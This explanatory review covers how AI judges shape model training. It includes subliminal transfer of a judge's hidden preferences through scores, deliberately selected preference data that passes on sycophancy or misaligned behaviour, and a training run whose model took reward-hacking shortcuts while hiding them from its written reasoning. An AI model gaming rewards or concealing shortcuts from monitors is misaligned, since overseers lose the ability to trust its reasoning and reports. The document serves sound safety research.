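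Stopping early also has limited use against this kind of exploit. A developer can stop training when a trusted score starts to fall, but in the reasoning-judge runs the gold score never started to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using several judges or sets of instructions together, training judges on manipulative answers, and updating the judges' instructions as students find new tricks.

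### Hidden preferences in a judge's labels

A judge may also have preferences unrelated to the task, and a student may pick these up without exploiting the judge's mistakes. The idea comes from work by Cloud and colleagues on subliminal learning, in which a student imitates text from a teacher with an unrelated trait, such as a fondness for an animal. The student can acquire the trait even when the text is only a list of numbers, and even after researchers filter it.

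In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether labels could do the same. The student and the judge were both copies of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and the judge favoured cats, lions or pandas. The judge evaluated sequences of numbers that the student had written, and the student trained on the resulting preference pairs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that those labels did carry the judge's traits. However, Magistrali and colleagues had first subtracted a neutral judge's assessment, which removes most of what all judges have in common and makes the trait easier to learn. The labels also came from a fixed set of answers collected before training.

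Kim and Choi asked whether a trait would also pass through ordinary GRPO, with one judge's full score as the reward. Their students were Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion). The judge was a copy of the student's original model that either had instructions to love a certain animal or had learned the preference through fine-tuning. Each student wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27, and no list could contain the animal's name.

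Instead of writing a verdict, the judge scored the student's list by the log-probability that it would have written the same list, summed over all the tokens. The teacher's scores in on-policy distillation are similar, but each token gets its own score.

Training changes a student's attitude to animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's preference. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, from the same starting model and on the same prompts, with judges that preferred different animals. For a pair of judges that love sloths and lemurs, the measure was

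transfer = ½ × (change with the sloth judge − change with the lemur judge)

where "change" is the change in log p(sloth) − log p(lemur), averaged over 40 statements about the student's favourite animal. In one set of eight pairs, this quantity changed by −0.59 with the sloth judge and −0.77 with the lemur judge. Both groups of students had moved towards lemurs, but those with the sloth judge had moved less, so the transfer was 0.09 in the direction of the judges' preferences.

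Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 designs, then dropped two in which the student broke the list rules too often. The remaining 46 designs each had 8 to 28 pairs of runs. Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 of them at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. In all 17, the student shifted toward the judge's preference, and six of the 17 used only numbers.

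The effects were small. A typical transfer of 0.035 in these designs means the odds of naming one animal over the other differ by about 7% between the two runs. In the largest case, they differed by about 18%. The students' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 designs and found a shift in two, but neither was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

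### How a preference passes through scores

The judge's preference first has to affect its scores. Judges that scored invented words favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges that scored numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, regardless of its real size. Most of this came from simply naming the animal in the instructions, since telling a judge that it hated the animal left its number preferences largely unchanged.

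The lists the judge favours must also be ones that affect the student's view of the animal when training reinforces them. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

learning rate × Σ (advantage of a list × k)

The sum covers all the lists in that step. For each list, k measures how much making the list more likely also increases the student's preference for sloths. The two are linked because the same parameters produce both the list and the animal's name.

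Suppose the sloth judge gives list A an advantage 0.1 higher than the lemur judge does, and list B an advantage 0.1 lower. If k is 2 for A and −1 for B, the difference in the sum is 0.1 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.3, which pushes the student towards sloths. If k is 2 for both lists, the terms cancel and the hidden preference has no effect. If k is −1 for A and 2 for B, the student moves towards lemurs instead.

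This also explains why transfer was patchy. A judge can have a strong preference that shows up clearly in its scores and still not affect the student, because the scores favour the wrong lists. But the approximation describes only the start of training. The student's lists and the values of k change as the student changes, and in some designs the push changed direction partway through training.

To test whether the scores transmitted the preference, Kim and Choi split each score into the two judges' average and the part on which the judges differed. In two designs with clear transfer, they trained students on the average alone. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence that the differences between the judges' scores caused the transfer, though it comes from only eight pairs of runs in each design.

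Replacing the scores with ranks within each group made no detectable difference in the same two designs. The order of the answers was enough to pass on the preference, so a judge that only ranks answers could also pass it on.

### Which judges pass on their traits

A developer training a weak student with a strong judge would normally choose a judge larger than the student, often from another company. Kim and Choi tested both conditions. They had Qwen judge the Llama student and Llama judge the Qwen student, and they also tried an eight-billion-parameter judge from each family. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 designs with a judge from the other family. They also detected none when they used the two larger judges in eight designs that had shown transfer, even though one of those judges was always from the student's own family.

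The animal preference also affected the other judges' scores, but on different lists. On the same lists, its effect on another model's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the scores of the student's own judge. Letters shared with the animal's name were the main exception, because every judge favoured them.

These null results are reassuring but don't rule out a small effect, since the comparisons with the other family used only eight pairs of runs per design. The judges' scores were also unusual. Most judge models read an answer and write a number or a verdict, which gives them fewer ways to express a slight preference between two lists of numbers. But ordinary answers have many more features that a judge could prefer. The experiment does not show which difference matters more.

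Preference data can carry a trait from one model to another if somebody selects it for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how Aden-Ali and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction and measured how much it increased the model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair. They used these measurements to select pairs. The pairs seemed unrelated to the instruction, but DPO training on them produced the instructed behaviour, including in different student models. A later experiment used this method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 to pass on sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. Deliberate selection on that scale is very different from a judge's incidental preferences, so the result is mainly a warning about preference data from untrusted sources.

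### Harmful traits and attempts to block them

Kim and Choi also gave judges traits that developers would not want in a product. They instructed some judges to love rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and compared them with judges told to love polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. At the end of training, six of the 12 designs showed transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. With some harsh judges, the Qwen student became more likely to describe itself as harsh. The students' probabilities implied that their choices shifted by at most about one percentage point.

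Several ordinary safeguards failed to stop transfer in these experiments:

- A filter for content would find nothing in lists that contain only numbers.
- All the students trained with a KL penalty, but a trait needs only a small change in the student, well within what the penalty allows.
- Subtracting the original model's score from the judge's score left the transfer in place.
- An audit of a judge's average behaviour would probably miss the trait, because it accounts for at most a few per cent of the variation in the scores.

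Changing the judge worked better. A developer can use a model from another family or a different fine-tuned copy of the same judge. Switching copies changed the transfer in line with how well the new copy's scores matched the values of k. Rewording the judge's instructions could also remove an effect, but less predictably.

Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training. The developer has the student write sample answers, then has the judge score them twice, first under instructions to favour a trait and then under instructions to favour its opposite. The developer then calculates whether the difference in scores would move the student. For the harmful traits, the three designs with the weakest match showed no transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the predicted direction. The check doesn't predict where a student will end up, since some designs later reversed. It also covers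 only traits someone has thought to test.

### Training that changes what a student discloses

If a judge reads the reasoning that a student writes before its answer, the student can improve its score by changing how it describes its behaviour, without changing the behaviour itself.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this happened. Google analysed the run, which wasn't part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earn a reward without properly doing the task. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model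 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was taking fewer.

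In a comparable run where the judge could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although both runs were small. Hiding the reasoning from the judge therefore helps preserve it as evidence, but doesn't stop the shortcuts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally trained on written reasoning, with less clear effects. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's conclusion that its accidental training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to grading in 8% of their reinforcement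 learning episodes.

Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If developers then use that model's reasoning as training examples for a later model, the later model may learn to leave the same things out of its own reasoning.
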